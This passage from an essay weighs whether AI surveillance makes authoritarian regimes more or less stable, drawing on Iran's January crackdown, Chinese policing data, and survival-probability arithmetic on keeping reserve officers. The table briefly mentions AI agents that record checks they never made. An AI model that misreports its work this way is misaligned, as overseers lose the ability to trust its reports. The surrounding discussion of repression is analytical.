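The Iranian authorities cut communications on 8 January and sent in armed men. Amnesty International verified videos and collected witness accounts of security forces firing rifles and shotguns at protesters from streets and rooftops, often at the head or torso. It identified these forces as the Revolutionary Guards (including their Basij battalions), police and plain-clothes agents. It says the authorities carried out massacres, mainly on 8 and 9 January. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January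 and was investigating 17,091 more. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, and that foreign Shia militias took part.

Iran International, an exile outlet, published one man's account of how the authorities recruited some of the gunmen. He described 50 to 60 men in a hall. Some looked like shopkeepers or office workers and were probably there under pressure, as he was. An intelligence official told the men they would help control riots. Those who had never used a gun got brief instruction, and the men were given temporary orders and weapons. We can't tell from one account how common this was, but it suggests that the state wanted more armed men than it already had.

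Iran's surveillance did not prevent an uprising. This is fair evidence about similar systems but weaker evidence about AI in general, because Iran's system was patchy and nobody knows how large the protests would have been without it. Software may also have helped with the 42,324 arrests that the same agency recorded, though the bulletin doesn't connect the two. But the killing that ended the protests required thousands of people willing to kill. A regime whose gunmen refused, as the Alpha unit did, would still have been in serious danger.

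The table sets each older cause of failure beside what AI does about it.

| Older cause | AI's effect | New weak point | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of watchers | Reduces the cost per person watched | One break-in can expose everyone's records | Good for China, though local security spending rose |
| Informants who shirk or invent | Reduces shirking more than invention | Staff or AI agents that record checks they never made | Moderate, from Chinese purchasing data |
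| Files nobody reads in time | Largely removes it | Too many false alerts, and shared blind spots | Strong that models can read the files, weak that police then act in time |
| Officers who won't act | Removes it for deleting posts and locking gates, leaves it for crowds | A few engineers who can alter or stop the system | Strong for censorship, very weak for armed force |
| Economic decline | Leaves it | Less welfare to soften a slump | Indirect, from Chinese county budgets |
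| Splits among leaders | Mostly leaves it | A rival who controls the surveillance system | Weak, mostly from reasoning |
| Lost foreign support | Leaves it | Foreign suppliers who can cut off access | A few cases of suppliers leaving |

### Small failures and rare large ones

Many of the new weak points would rarely cause failures, but the failures they did cause could do great damage. If every province uses the same model, for example, it can miss the same movement everywhere at once. AI could therefore leave a regime with fewer small failures but a greater risk of a disastrous one.

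There is decent evidence that AI removes older causes of failure, since face recognition seems to reduce routine unrest. The claim that it adds new ones rests mostly on calculations and on failures in other fields, such as a faulty software update. No regime is known to have fallen because its AI failed.

Even a small increase in the risk that a regime falls could outweigh the benefit of less local unrest. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling in any year, which gives it a 67 percent chance of surviving 20 years. If AI cut local unrest by a quarter but raised the yearly risk to 3 percent, the chance of surviving would drop to 54 percent. If AI instead lowered the yearly risk to 1 percent by stopping small protests before they grew, the chance of surviving would rise to 82 percent.

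A ruler couldn't tell from experience which of these was happening. He would see local unrest fall within a year or two, but regimes last 50 years on average with a 2 percent annual risk of collapse and 33 years with a 3 percent risk, so he might rule for decades without learning which risk he faced.

Small protests can also be useful to a ruler. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that the central government learns from local unrest what local officials would rather hide. If software prevents a protest over unpaid wages but nobody pays the wages, the central government may not find out until workers in many towns are angry.

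Any number I drew from this evidence would be a guess, but the balance between the weak points AI removes and those it adds probably varies by regime. A regime that uses AI to sort leads and keeps its officers and informants gets most of the benefit and little of the added risk. That risk grows as the regime dismisses the people who could take over if the software failed.

### The price of keeping a reserve

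Keeping a reserve would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong. Suppose the province keeps 1,000 officers it no longer needs, at $20,000 each, and pays a second supplier $10 million to run a separate system, for a total of $30 million a year. If this lowers the yearly chance of losing control from 3 to 2 percent, it is worth the money to a ruler who values keeping control at more than $3 billion ($30 million divided by 0.01). A province of a million people might produce more than that in a year, so a ruler who could lose everything should probably pay.

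His officials may not keep officers in reserve. A police chief with 1,000 idle officers looks wasteful every year, and he may have retired before anyone needs them. Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. If that continues, street forces will shrink without anyone deciding to give up the reserve.

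Reserve officers also need practice. The province could make one of its ten districts work without the software each month. If officers there found half as many targets as usual, the province would find about 5 percent fewer overall. The second supplier's system also needs testing, because it adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

A reserve of officers also brings back some of the dangers that AI was supposed to reduce. According to Xu, rulers prefer digital surveillance partly because a large staff could threaten the dictator. The 1,000 officers who could keep order during a software failure could also refuse to fire on a crowd, or help a general take power.
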